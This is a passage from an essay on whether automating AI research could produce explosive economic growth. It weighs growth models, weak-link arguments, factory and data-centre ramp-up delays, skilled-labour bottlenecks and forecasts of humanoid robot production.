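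*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity (infinite growth in the model) within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

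Some of this acceleration would avoid ramp-up altogether, because a better algorithm runs on existing computers as soon as somebody installs it. The investment loop is slower because it depends on physical goods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI raises output, the extra output pays for more computing power, and that makes AI more capable again. The same loop can describe a single AI company, which can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but the world as a whole can only buy chips that some fab has made.

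Data centres are quicker to build than fabs. xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as typical and forecasts one to three for the largest. If the data centres' chips have to come from new fabs, the simulation's six years are too short for two building cycles as long as the one for TSMC's first Arizona plant. An explosion on that schedule would therefore have to come mostly from software and from better use of existing factories.

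*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models another route to explosive growth, in which AI needs data to automate tasks and a larger economy produces more data. Accumulating only data or only capital gives finite growth, but accumulating both makes output unbounded within a finite time. Ramp-up would slow both halves of this loop, because a new plant produces little output and little production data in its first months.

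### Weak links

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, agrees that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects growth to respond slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can already invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that AI has to automate the vast majority of the weak links before growth accelerates.

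A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose that AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that those tasks account for a share $s$ of the economy's costs. If other tasks are poor substitutes for them, output rises by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Automating half the economy would double output, automating 90% would multiply it by 10, and automating 99% by 100. The exact figures depend on how easily one task can replace another.

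This arithmetic also supports Erdil and Besiroglu's point, since going from 90% to 99% adds far more output than everything before it. Both sides think the last tasks are decisive but disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to estimate the pace from American history. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, and the gains take years to build up. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that in one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable some time after 2100. Their paper is preliminary, and its numbers may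 change.

Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, according to the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner than they assume. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) finds the case for slower growth convincing for the next ten to twenty years.

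In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limits outside the factory also slow innovation, because much knowledge comes only from trying things in real conditions and organisations then take a long time to adapt. Factories, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, partly because owners had to reorganise their plants around them. This is a strong argument about existing firms. It applies less to a new plant designed around AI from the start, but the owner of such a plant still has to learn from its equipment and convince customers.

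### Is ramp-up a weak link or only a delay?

In the lag model, a delay alone would have to last about 14 years to slow growth to 13%, the rate in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. No ordinary plant takes that long to start up, so their slower growth has to come from tasks that people still do. Long ramp-ups therefore give their view little support, but ramp-ups that depend on scarce people would give it much more.

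Concrete that takes a week to harden delays a building but does not limit how many buildings can be built, because a thousand slabs can harden at the same time. Burn-in and the slow cooling of glass are similar, provided there are enough test benches and furnaces. These waits belong in $L$. They slow each round of growth, but the economy can partly compensate by starting more plants in each round.

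The shortage of skilled installers in Arizona was different, because an installer working on that fab could not work on another. If ten fabs had started at once, they would have waited for the same people. Until robots can do this work, or AI can train enough new technicians, the shortage limits how many plants can ramp up. It is a weak link in Jones's sense, and adding money or factories elsewhere does little to relieve it.

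People who expect explosive growth can reply that their argument already assumes AI that does physical work as well as people, so skilled labour would no longer be scarce. Davidson and Hadshar also expect AI to guide ordinary workers well before robots can replace them. This guidance would help with installation, although new technicians would still need practice.

Sceptics can answer that the first capable robots will need a ramp-up of their own. Denain and Rivière imagine a sudden surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027, with ordinary human managers running the expansion. They expect factories to spend much of 2028 building capacity, and they think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider five to ten million plausible if the supply of precision gears for the joints expands fast enough. The forecast leaves out robots that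 help build other robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.
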